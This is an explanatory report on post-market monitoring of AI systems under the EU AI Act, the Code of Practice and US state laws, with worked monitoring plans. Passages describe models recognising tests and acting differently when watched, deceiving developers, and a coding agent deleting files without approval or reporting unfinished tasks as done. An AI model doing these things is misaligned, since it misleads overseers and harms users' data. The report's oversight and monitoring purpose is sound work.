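# Post-market monitoring of general-purpose and frontier AI systems

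## What post-market monitoring is and why testing before release is not enough

In post-market monitoring, a company finds out how its product behaves once people are using it and acts on what it learns. The idea comes from drug safety, and other industries have their own versions. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) mentions the US Food and Drug Administration, which tracks the effects of medicines across the population, and transport safety boards, whose accident investigations have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries.

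The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines post-market monitoring as everything that providers of AI systems do to collect and review experience from the use of those systems, in order to spot any need for immediate corrective or preventive action (European Commission, *Article 3*). American agencies prefer the term "post-deployment monitoring" and define it more broadly. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counts any kind of measurement as monitoring, continuous or not, once a system is at least partly operational. The European definition includes a purpose, so a company that records its system's error rate every day but never uses the figure to decide anything would meet the American definition but hardly the European one.

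### The monitoring cycle in a hospital

An invented example shows who takes part. A company, the model provider, trains a large language model and sells access to it through an API, which lets other companies' software send text to the model and receive text back. A second company, the downstream provider, uses the API to build a triage tool for emergency departments. A nurse types in a patient's complaint, and the tool suggests how soon a doctor should see the patient. A hospital, the deployer, buys the tool, and its nurses are the users. Public authorities supervise the companies.

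To monitor the tool, the downstream provider collects its suggestions, the nurses' corrections, complaints and, where the hospital agrees, patient outcomes. Somebody then has to notice a pattern, for instance that patients over 80 whom the tool rated as least urgent come back within two days more often than younger patients with the same rating. Such a pattern is a signal, which is a reason to look further but may have an innocent explanation. The provider therefore checks whether older patients come back more often whatever their rating, whether the night nurses type shorter notes, and whether the model provider changed the model in March. If the tool is at fault, the provider rewrites its instructions, warns hospitals, restricts its use or withdraws it. The provider then revises the estimates that proved wrong in its pre-release risk assessment, and adds a test to catch this failure in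 the next version before it reaches patients.

The last step is easy to skip, though some papers treat it as central. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes assessment after deployment as comparing real outcomes with the earlier risk analysis and looking for new risks. For health care, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) argues that findings from use must inform the requirements, training and tests of the next version, and treats a formal procedure for this as future work. Participants in NIST's workshops complained about the middle of the cycle, where it was unclear what anyone should do with an anomaly after detecting it.

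### What each party can and cannot see

No single party in the example holds enough information to run the whole cycle alone.

| Party | Can see | Cannot see without help |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Traffic through its API, as far as its contracts allow; its own changes to the model; similar failures at many customers | The patient, and what the nurse did with the suggestion |
| Downstream provider | The tool's instructions and settings; logs from the hospitals that share them | The model's training data and inner workings; changes to the model that nobody announces |
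| Hospital (deployer) | Patient records, staffing, the way nurses work with the tool | Whether other hospitals have the same trouble; whether the model or the tool is at fault |
| Nurse (user) | The patient and the suggestion side by side | Patterns beyond a few shifts |
| Regulator | What companies and hospitals report, and their answers to its questions | Everyday use, and incidents that nobody reports |

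Stein and Dunlop sort the information into three kinds, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* uses the same division. Integration information covers which companies have built the model into which products, and it is held mainly by the model provider or the cloud company that hosts the model. Usage information, such as logs and flagged misuse, comes from the application. Impact and incident information covers actual harm. In the example, this information is in the hospital's records, at the far end of the chain from the only company that can retrain the model.

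Some of the barriers to sharing data are legal. Rao and colleagues, citing Pratt and Tanjaya, write that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent, and that privacy promises to business customers can also block sharing. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* says that monitoring across organisations is also limited because hospitals keep their data in separate stores. It proposes dividing the work by what each side can observe. Developers would track the product's stability and any drift (a gradual change in performance), and the organisations that adopt the product would check whether it is safe in their clinical routine.

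Information also fails to reach companies further down the chain. *Silent Updates* (2026) examines how companies disclose changes to models after release. It notes that disclosure after deployment was among the weakest areas across providers in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on openness. For the triage tool, this means the downstream provider may have tested it in January on a model that is slightly different by June.

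Nurses and patients have the most direct evidence but the least reason to report it. NIST's participants expected people to ignore automatic surveys or answer them only when unhappy. Patients also may not know that an AI tool was used in their care. Regulators depend on information from others, and in June 2024, before the AI Act was in force, Stein and Dunlop found that companies reported AI incidents only through voluntary programmes.

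### Model and system

The two companies in the example sell different kinds of product, which the law treats differently. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and others can build it into many applications. An AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence its surroundings. Citing the Act's preamble, the European Commission explains in its published answers to common questions that a model is an essential component of a system but is not a system on its own, because it lacks parts such as a user interface. An agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, normally counts as a system because it adds other parts to a model. The Act's definition of post-market monitoring covers only systems, and providers of general-purpose models have separate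 duties.

The boundary between the model and the system is less clear. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and went through more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found that most official definitions descend from texts of the OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries, and that each revision of those texts blurred the boundary further. They propose a definition that is simple to apply, in which the model consists of the parameters, which are the numbers set by training, and the architecture, which specifies how to compute with them, while everything else belongs to the system.

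In the triage tool, the instructions that the downstream provider places before every request and the database of clinical guidelines that the tool consults are therefore part of the system. A small set of extra parameters, trained on nurses' notes and added to the model's original ones, would be part of the model. Filters that screen requests and replies are harder to classify, because a filter with trained parameters can count as part of the model under the paper's test, yet the paper's discussion of EU law treats filters as components of the system. Companies' own labels are no guide to the distinction. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and a "system card" for GPT-4, as its products grew to include more than the model alone.

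Whether a fault lies in the model or in the product built on it determines who can repair it and how many other products may share it. If the bad ratings for older patients come from the tool's instructions, the downstream provider can quickly rewrite them, and no other product is affected. If they come from the parameters, only the model provider can retrain the model, and every other medical product built on it may have the same defect. Where the fault lay was also the central question in a criminal case in Shanghai. In September 2025, a court there convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app that ran on another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. As Sun and colleagues recount it, the defendants argued that the model could produce such text anyway, but the court focused on what they had done around the model, including altering instructions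 and weakening safety constraints. A model provider that monitored its model only through its own tests would not have seen these changes.

General-purpose models also do not suit the way hospitals used to monitor AI. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) explains that earlier medical systems each did one task and were trained on a defined group of patients. Hospitals monitored each model because its performance was bound to decline as patients and illnesses changed. One language model may now do many tasks in the same hospital, so the paper proposes organising monitoring by capability instead of by model.

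### What tests before release miss

NIST AI 800-4 explains why testing before release is not enough, drawing on three workshops and a literature review. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held the workshops online in April and May 2025: one for 33 federal specialists, one for 26 invited specialists from universities, civil society and industry, and a larger one with 157 attendees. The report puts the number of outside experts at about 200 and total attendance at over 250, although the three counts add up to only 216. Staff also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and adding others from their references and from attendees' suggestions, with a cut-off of June 2025. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme, and excerpts from the papers were sorted under the same themes.

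This process identified six kinds of monitoring: whether the system works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and how it affects society. The method is suited to mapping practitioners' concerns, though the participants had a professional interest in monitoring. It cannot measure how often tests miss a failure, so those figures have to come from other sources.

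Real use is more varied than any test. Evaluations before release mostly take place in controlled settings, where the evaluators choose the questions. The nurses in the example will type abbreviations, misspellings and half-sentences about conditions that nobody thought to include. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, concludes that scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) do not reliably predict behaviour in the real world. It cites a medical study in which models with strong scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. That figure is the number of interactions, not failures, so it does not show how common the unsafe answers were.

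Outputs also vary when the input stays the same. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and the software usually picks each piece with some randomness from the likely candidates. A model may label the same patient note "urgent" on Monday and "can wait" on Tuesday. A test that asks each question once records only one of several possible answers. Evaluators should repeat each question, but they may still miss answers that the model rarely gives.

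Testing before release also cannot cover everything that people attach to a model afterwards. Stein and Dunlop point out that performance may change when someone connects a system to a web browser or another tool, and that nobody can foresee every interaction between two AI systems. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) quantified part of this problem by studying scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it work in steps and use tools. The study found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, and that one format does not predict the size of the gap. It concludes that tests through the bare API misjudge models that will work as agents, and recommends that evaluators cover the full range of set-ups in which companies intend to use the model. Such tests would narrow the gap between testing and actual use, but they would still leave out the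 set-ups that customers invent afterwards.

The remaining reason is that some models can tell when they are being tested. If a model behaves differently as a result, its test results no longer show how it will behave in use. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes this danger. The institute separates unprompted remarks about being tested, which a model may make in its reasoning or its answers, from the ability to distinguish tests from real use when asked. For comparison, it used records of its own staff's work with Claude Code, a coding agent. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures the ability to tell tests from real use by asking models to classify 746 records, 413 from evaluations and 333 from deployment.

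A system that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, and Rao and colleagues say only that such cases raise a suspicion. Monitoring real use avoids artificial scenarios, since the patients and tasks are genuine, but it has a similar weakness. The report also quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who warns that a system aware of being monitored could change its behaviour and give a misleading picture of its capabilities.

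### Evaluation, blocking and monitoring

Evaluation before release and monitoring after it use many of the same techniques. A provider can rerun its old test questions on the live product every month, and under NIST's broad definition that counts as monitoring. But the two carry different risks. An evaluator can test the triage tool on a thousand invented heart attacks, including rare forms that the hospital may not see for years, without harming anyone. Monitoring can detect a failure only once the tool has made it with a real patient. That is why NIST describes monitoring as a complement to evaluation. A provider that released an untested tool and promised to watch it closely would be testing it on its first patients.

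Real-time blocking is easily confused with post-market monitoring because engineers often call the blocking software a monitor. A filter checks a single request or reply and blocks it within moments if it matches something the designers already know is dangerous. Suppose the triage tool has a filter that removes any advice on drug doses. Even if the filter works perfectly, it won't catch the problem with the ratings for patients over 80, because each rating looks reasonable on its own and the fault appears only across hundreds of cases. To find the fault, someone has to compare the ratings with what happened to the patients. The filter's records are still useful to that person, because a sudden rise in blocked replies may be the first sign that the model has changed.

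## Finding out which duties apply

To find out what the law requires it to monitor, a company needs to answer five questions. Is its product a model, a system or both? If it is a system, is it high-risk under the AI Act, meaning that it serves a listed sensitive use or forms part of a regulated product? If it is a model, is it labelled as having systemic risk, as the most capable general-purpose models are? Which company counts as the provider? Has that company signed the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 for providers of general-purpose models?

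The Act requires only some providers to monitor their AI after release. Providers of high-risk systems have a detailed monitoring duty, providers of models with systemic risk have looser duties, and neither set of duties covers most other products. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives an estimate from the time of the original proposal that 85 per cent of AI systems would face no requirements.

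### Sorting the product

Some companies must follow both the rules for models and the rules for systems. A laboratory that trains a language model and offers it to the public through a chat window, for example, provides both the model and the system around it.

A system can be high-risk under Article 6(1) or Article 6(2). Article 6(1) covers AI that is itself a product under the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, where those laws require an outside body to check the product. Medical devices and lifts are examples of such products. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. Annex III therefore covers the hospital tool in the previous section, which is probably also a medical device. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider sets in its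 instructions, advertising and technical documents. A provider can treat an Annex III system as not high-risk if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because the system only does a narrow clerical task, but it must document that assessment. This exemption never applies to systems that profile people.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and redefined "safety component". Its preamble excludes functions that serve only convenience, user assistance or efficiency. The definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, so a manufacturer can't avoid it by calling a dangerous part a convenience.

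As a rough test, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Providers of such models must provide documentation and have a copyright policy, but they have no duty to monitor the models. Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have the "high-impact capabilities" that put it in the systemic-risk class. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and it explains in its answers on agents that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in such a designation.

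The provider is whoever develops the product, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that retrains somebody else's model becomes the provider of the resulting model if the extra training takes more than about a third of the computation used to train the original. The triage company could train a few extra parameters on nurses' notes and stay far below that threshold.

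The company would then be the provider of the system only. Article 25 requires it and the model provider to agree in writing on what information and technical access the model provider will give. The Omnibus made breaches of this obligation subject to fines, which small downstream providers can cite when a large supplier does not answer.

### What Article 72 requires

Article 72, the Act's article on post-market monitoring, applies to providers of high-risk systems. A company that only supplies the model inside such a system has no duty under the article, however capable the model is. The European Commission's *Article 72* gives the current wording.

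Paragraph 1 requires the provider to set up and document a monitoring system that is proportionate to the technology and its risks. For example, a firm with one tool for sorting technicians' CVs can do less monitoring than a firm whose software ranks a million applicants a year.

Paragraph 2 requires the provider to actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, from deployers or other sources. Because collection must be active, a complaints address is not enough if nobody checks the complaints against other information. The data must allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still complies with Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which contains the requirements on risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight, accuracy and security. The duty covers unforeseen harms even though the test is compliance, because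 Article 9 on risk management requires the provider to evaluate new risks that the monitoring data reveal. Where relevant, the analysis must cover interaction with other AI systems. The duty does not cover sensitive operational data of police forces that use the system.

Under paragraph 3, the provider needs a written monitoring plan. The plan must exist before the product goes on sale because it is part of the technical documentation, which must exist by then.

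Under paragraph 4, if a product such as a medical device already has a monitoring system and plan under the EU product laws in Section A of Annex I, the provider may add the AI elements to them instead of setting up a second system, as long as protection stays equivalent. Banks and insurers with high-risk systems for credit or insurance have the same option.

Deployers hold much of the data that paragraph 2 requires, and Article 26 sets out their duties. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to competent people, keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, monitor the system's operation and inform the provider where relevant. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authority and suspend use. If it identifies a serious incident,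 meaning one that leads to death, serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights, it must inform the provider first and then the authorities.

Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use". If the instructions for the triage tool don't include comparing its ratings with what later happened to patients, the hospital can fulfil Article 26 without making that comparison. A provider that wants outcome data should therefore request it in the instructions.

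### When the duties begin

The Omnibus changed the status of the plan's template as well as the dates. Article 72 had required the Commission to lay down a binding template, with a list of elements every plan must contain, by February 2026. It now requires guidance that includes a template, which the preamble describes as voluntary to give providers the flexibility to fit the monitoring to their own organisation.

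| Rule | Original date | Date since the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Template for the monitoring plan | 2 February 2026 (binding) | 2 September 2027 (guidance with a voluntary template) |
| Requirements for Annex III systems, such as recruitment tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Articles 72 and 73 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 (unchanged) |
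| Article 55, on models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 (unchanged) |

Providers of Annex III systems were to have had six months between the template and the duties. They now have three.

The fourth row of the table is correct, although it looks like a mistake. Article 113 sets 2 August 2026 as the Act's general date of application, with some exceptions. EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the consolidated text, in which the later dates for high-risk systems apply only to Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Article 72 and Article 73, on reporting serious incidents, are in Chapter IX, and none of the exceptions covers that chapter. Formally, both articles have applied since August 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the same date.

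In practice, these duties do not bind anyone yet. Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in Section 1, and the requirements providers must measure their systems against are in Section 2. Until those sections apply, no system is legally high-risk and no company is the provider of one. This is an inference from the Act's structure, since the Omnibus does not say so explicitly. An authority that wanted to enforce Article 72 in 2026 would have to explain how a system can be high-risk before the article that classifies it applies.

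A second provision, Article 111(2), may matter more in the long run. It exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. According to the Omnibus's preamble, one unit lawfully on the market before that date is enough, and further units of the same type and model may follow without new obligations while the design remains unchanged. So a recruitment tool launched in November 2027 and left unchanged could stay outside Article 72 indefinitely. Few products built on language models stay unchanged for long, though, and it is unclear from the text whether switching to a newer model counts as a significant design change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Commission's FAQ still gave the older cut-off dates in August 2026, which is a reason to check the regulation itself.

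The Omnibus moved machinery out of the main high-risk regime and obliges the Commission to add requirements reflecting Articles 72 and 73 to the EU's machinery law. These requirements are to apply by 2 August 2028.

### Models with systemic risk

Article 55 gives providers of models with systemic risk four duties. They must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks from the model's use. They must track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. They must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) distinguishes this reporting duty from the one in Article 73 and covers only the Article 73 duty.

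Recital 114 of the Act's preamble lists post-market monitoring as one example of how these providers should continuously assess and mitigate risk, but Article 55 does not use the term. Courts can use a recital to help interpret a duty, but a recital cannot create one.

The full duty is in Measure 3.5 of the Code's chapter on safety and security. A signatory commits to gathering information after release, for example from user feedback and incident reports, to learn whether the model's systemic risks are still acceptable and whether its Model Report, the document that justifies the release to the AI Office, needs an update. If the signatory runs its own products on the model, the monitoring also covers the model's behaviour in them.

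Signing the Code gives a company an accepted way to argue that it complies with the law, but the AI Office may still find the argument unconvincing. Article 55(2) allows providers to rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until the EU has a harmonised standard, a technical norm with official recognition. A company that follows such a standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities must treat it as compliant until they can show otherwise. According to the preamble of the Omnibus, codes of practice grant no such presumption and have "limited legal effect". The amendment also removed the Commission's option of approving a code by a binding act.

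A provider that has not signed the Code remains bound by Article 55 and must show "alternative adequate means of compliance". Meta declined to sign in July 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains Measure 3.5. In its guidelines, the Commission expects a provider outside the Code to explain its own measures, for example by comparing them with the Code point by point, and warns that such a provider may receive more requests for information. The provider would probably still need some monitoring, because it cannot assess risks that stem from use, or keep track of incidents, without some way of finding out about them. But it avoids the Code's detailed commitments, such as following the model into the company's own products. If it does only the minimum, the AI Office has to argue from a few general words in Article 55 that this is too little, and no court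 has yet ruled on how much those words require.

### Who supervises

The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, acting through the AI Office (Article 88). The Office may monitor whether providers comply, including whether signatories keep to the Code, and downstream providers may lodge complaints (Article 89). A panel of independent scientists can alert the Office to a risk (Article 90). The Office can demand documents (Article 91). If these are not enough, or if it is investigating systemic risks, it can evaluate the model through the API or the source code (Article 92). It can then request that the provider comply, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).

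According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, enforcement of these obligations starts in August 2026, a year after the obligations began. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Office can request information and carry out inspections, but none of its powers lets it continuously see how people use a model.

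National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, however, the AI Office has sole authority over a system when the same company or corporate group also provides the general-purpose model it is built on. The office also supervises AI within very large online platforms and search engines. Serious incidents involving high-risk systems under its supervision are reported to the AI Office instead of the national authority. National authorities still supervise several excepted fields, including regulated products, critical infrastructure, and AI for the administration of justice. They also supervise deployers outside the provider's group.

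The Omnibus empowers the Office to enter premises, copy records, and order a company to retain data and explain its system. The Office can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover for each day a company refuses. The power to order retention matters for monitoring because the Office cannot examine logs that a company has deleted.

If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks access to information about the model inside, it can ask the AI Office for that information. Within 30 days, the Office must supply whatever it considers relevant.

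### American state laws

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 72, and state laws on frontier AI apply based on the developer's size rather than the product's use. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

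All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and must notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents. These include harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, a loss of control that injures somebody, and a model that deceives its developer outside a test in a way that raises catastrophic risk. The large developers must also publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to such incidents. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using the models inside the company, a subject the EU's Article 72 does not cover.

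A company has to look for incidents in order to report them, and a published framework can hold it to the monitoring method it chose. But California's SB 53 does not require systematic collection of performance data, and it does not cover the everyday failures of a recruitment tool. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, is similar. From 1 January 2027, it will require large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework and to report incidents. Illinois also has a frontier law, SB 315, and a provider should check its thresholds before assuming that compliance in California is enough.

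### One model in three products

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, has annual revenue of two billion dollars and has signed the Code. It runs a general chatbot on the model. It also sells an open-ended agent that writes and runs software, handles files and sends messages for its customers. A separate software firm buys access to the model and builds a tool that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain uses the tool to hire staff.

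| Product | Status in the EU | Who must monitor | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | General-purpose, with systemic risk | The laboratory: Article 55, and Measure 3.5 because it signed | AI Office |
| Chatbot | Ordinary system | The laboratory, under Measure 3.5 only | AI Office |
| Recruitment tool | High-risk under Annex III | The software firm: Article 72 from December 2027; the supermarket: Article 26 from the same date | National authority |
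| Open-ended agent | Ordinary system, unless intended for a high-risk use | The laboratory, under Measure 3.5 only | AI Office |

Under California's SB 53, the laboratory is a large frontier developer, and the software firm and the supermarket have no duties. If the laboratory had trained its model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, it would keep its European duties but have none under SB 53.

The duties are clearest for the recruitment tool. The software firm must have a plan that could reveal whether the tool has started to mark down applicants with career gaps, and the supermarket must pass on what it notices. If the cause lies in the model, the firm can rely on its written agreement with the laboratory. If the laboratory had built the tool itself, it would have the same duties as the firm, and the AI Office would supervise it.

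It is harder to tell which duties apply to the chatbot, because its intended purpose is general conversation, but a manager at a small company can paste in twenty CVs and ask for a ranking. If the laboratory's terms forbid this and the company adopts it as standard practice, the company has arguably changed the system's purpose. Article 25 would then make the company the provider of a high-risk system, and it would have to write a monitoring plan. Few small companies will know about this duty. If the laboratory instead advertises the chatbot for recruitment, the duty falls on the laboratory. Where national authorities suspect that a general-purpose system usable for a high-risk purpose breaks the rules, Article 75(2) of the Act requires them to work with the AI Office.

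The agent can do the most damage without human help because it acts on files and accounts, but its autonomy does not make it high-risk. The Omnibus lists "Agentic AI" among the technology codes that describe what certification bodies are competent to assess, but these codes do not determine whether a system is high-risk. Article 72 applies to an agent intended for sorting job applications but not to one intended for general office work. Monitoring the laboratory's agent therefore depends on Measure 3.5, which the laboratory signed up to voluntarily. Otherwise, only the general wording of Article 55 would apply.

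### A powerful model that does not write

EvolutionaryScale's biological model ESM3 is a test case for whether these rules apply beyond chatbots. It works with the sequence, structure and function of proteins. Researchers supply the parts they know and the model fills in the rest, which lets them design proteins that do not exist in nature. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) would like the AI Act's duties for the most capable models to apply to ESM3, but conclude in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that they probably do not.

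They are concerned about biological weapons. They compared ESM3's functions with a seven-step chain from the intention to attack to the release of a pathogen, and judged that the model could make four of the steps easier: design, learning from tests, building and weaponisation. They call these ratings subjective, and other researchers they cite doubt that today's biological tools add much to the real danger. The legal analysis does not depend on resolving this disagreement.

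Only a general-purpose model can carry systemic risk under the Act. Several passages support counting ESM3 as general-purpose. The preamble treats models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training as general, and even the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion. Annex XIII, the list of criteria for designation, mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. The preamble also lists lower barriers to weapons development among systemic risks. The Commission's guidelines weigh against this, because they use the ability to generate language as a criterion, whereas ESM3 generates proteins, and they give models of physical systems as an example of what is out of scope. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the AI Office will probably follow them until it does.

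Training computation is a second obstacle. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations for ESM3's smallest version, above the guidelines' 10²³, but that figure cannot be right for a model of its size. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter per unit of training data. The smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters, and the paper reports 771 billion units of training data, which gives about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations. The largest version, with 98 billion parameters, comes to 4.5 × 10²³, much closer to the published figure. The largest version therefore meets the guidelines' computation test but not the language test, while the smallest, which anyone can download, meets neither. All versions are below both the 10²⁵ operations at which the Act presumes systemic risk and California's threshold of 10²⁶.

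The Commission could still designate the model if it first read "general-purpose" more broadly than its guidelines do. The paper calls this the easiest short-term remedy and proposes revising the guidelines as well. Parliament and the member states could also amend the Act so that a model can carry systemic risk without being general-purpose, though that would take much longer. A provider in this field may also argue that its model is exempt, because the Act as amended excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). EvolutionaryScale would find this difficult to argue because it also offers commercial licences.

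Designation would only partly help with monitoring. The company runs the two larger versions behind its API, where it already filters requests and could watch for suspicious patterns of use. The small version runs on users' computers, and the company receives no record of what they ask it to design.

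## Writing the monitoring plan and gathering the data

An auditor can only use a monitoring plan if they can tell when the provider has broken it. If a provider writes that it regularly reviews user feedback and takes appropriate action, nobody can show that it broke this promise, whatever it does afterwards. Suppose the provider instead commits its evaluation team to checking 2,000 finished tasks every day and, if more than 10 per cent are wrong, requires the head of the team to compare the current model with the previous one within two days. An auditor can then pick any day, ask for the 2,000 results and check whether the head did what the plan required.

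To write a plan of this kind, the provider settles seven things for each risk:

- the indicator, which is the event it counts
- the data source
- the denominator, which is the number of tasks in which the event could have happened
- the sampling rate, which is the share of those tasks that a person or a program checks
- the alarm threshold, at which somebody has to act
- the person responsible
- the action, with a deadline

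Without these seven items, a provider will find it hard to show that it would have noticed a problem, although neither Article 72 nor the Code prescribes them.

### The Code's list and METR's draft

The *Code of Practice* (2025) gives its signatories a lot of discretion in how they monitor their models. Under Measure 3.5, they gather information about a model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do), its affordances (what its tools and surroundings allow it to do) and its effects. The measure lists eleven example methods, which signatories must take into account, but they don't have to use all of them.

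The risk estimates that the Code requires are also a sensible basis for alarm thresholds, although the Code does not present them that way. Measure 3.4 requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. If an estimate assumes that fewer than 20 tasks per million give real help to an attacker, a measured rate of 25 per million contradicts it. Under Measure 1.2, such a result can lead to a broader assessment or a completely new one.

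METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models, has drafted a framework that a company could adapt, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). It is written from the point of view of an imaginary developer and follows the Code closely. METR does not present it as a model of good practice, and warns in the November version that it may not fully comply with the Code and is probably not state of the art.

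The draft's monitoring section commits a company to user surveys, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties, searches of software repositories and more, but it has no denominators, sampling rates or thresholds. Other parts are more exact. In one example, a model enters a higher risk tier for cyberattacks when it succeeds half of the time on challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. A company that copied the monitoring section unchanged could hardly fail an audit against it, because the section calls for technical monitoring only "where feasible".

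The sections on responsibility and on updates are more useful. METR has a board committee oversee the work, while the heads of research or product are responsible for the risks and manage the response to incidents. A chief risk officer who does not run research or product monitors them, and internal auditors check the whole process. Under this division, a monitoring plan cannot let the head of a product decide alone that an alarm about the product was false.

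The draft also lists events that require a new version of the Model Report. These include new capabilities from further training or new tools, a change in how people use the model, and serious incidents or near misses with this model or a similar one. A provider can copy this list into the actions in its plan.

### Three entries for a coding agent

In this example, a provider's coding agent reads and writes files, runs commands and handles 10 million tasks a day. Contracts covering 3 million of these tasks forbid the provider from keeping the tasks' contents, so it can examine only the other 7 million. In 2 million of those, the agent deletes at least one file. The table shows three entries from the provider's plan and adds each indicator's usual level, which is needed to judge the threshold. All the figures are fictional.

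| | Unauthorised deletion of files | Help with cyberattacks | Rise in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Deletions that the user neither requested nor approved | Tasks that give real help in attacking a computer without its owner's permission | Tasks that the agent reports as finished although the result does not do what the user asked |
| Data source | The record of commands the agent ran | Task logs and analysts' judgments | Logged tasks, which checkers rerun and test |
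| Denominator | 2 million visible tasks a day with deletions | 7 million visible tasks a day | The tasks in the sample |
| Sampling rate | A program scans every deletion; staff read all of the roughly 200 it flags each day | A classifier scans every task; analysts read 100 of the roughly 700 it flags each day | 2,000 random tasks a day |
| Usual level | 10 a day, or 5 per million | 12 per million | 8 per cent |
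| Alarm threshold | 20 in one day | 20 per million over a week | 10 per cent on any day |
| Person responsible | Head of the agent product | Head of misuse investigations | Head of evaluation |
| Action | Within 4 hours, require the user's approval for every deletion; undo the latest release if the rise began with it | Within 24 hours, suspend the accounts and tighten the filters; within 5 working days, decide with the chief risk officer whether the Model Report still holds | Within 2 days, rerun the sample on the previous version; restore it if it does better |

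The denominator for deletions leaves out tasks in which the agent could not have made this mistake. If the provider divided by all 7 million visible tasks, the rate would fall whenever customers asked more questions that involve no files, even if the agent had become no safer. The threshold of 20 allows for chance. If deletions happen independently and average 10 a day, chance alone will produce 20 or more on about one day in 290, so the head of product can expect roughly one false alarm a year. The next section covers more refined ways to separate a signal from chance.

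For cyberattacks, the provider has to estimate the rate from a sample. In a week the classifier, a program trained to recognise such tasks, flags about 4,900 tasks, and the analysts read 700 of them. If 84 of the 700 (12 per cent) are real, that suggests about 588 real cases among all the flagged tasks. Dividing 588 by the week's 49 million visible tasks gives a rate of 12 per million.

That figure excludes every attack the classifier misses. Random sampling is a poor way to find those, since at a rate of 12 per million an analyst would have to read about 83,000 tasks to find one case. The provider therefore needs a program that scans every task and another method for finding what the program misses. It should also set a threshold of one case for the gravest outcomes, such as a confirmed attack on a hospital, so that it can respond without waiting for a weekly rate.

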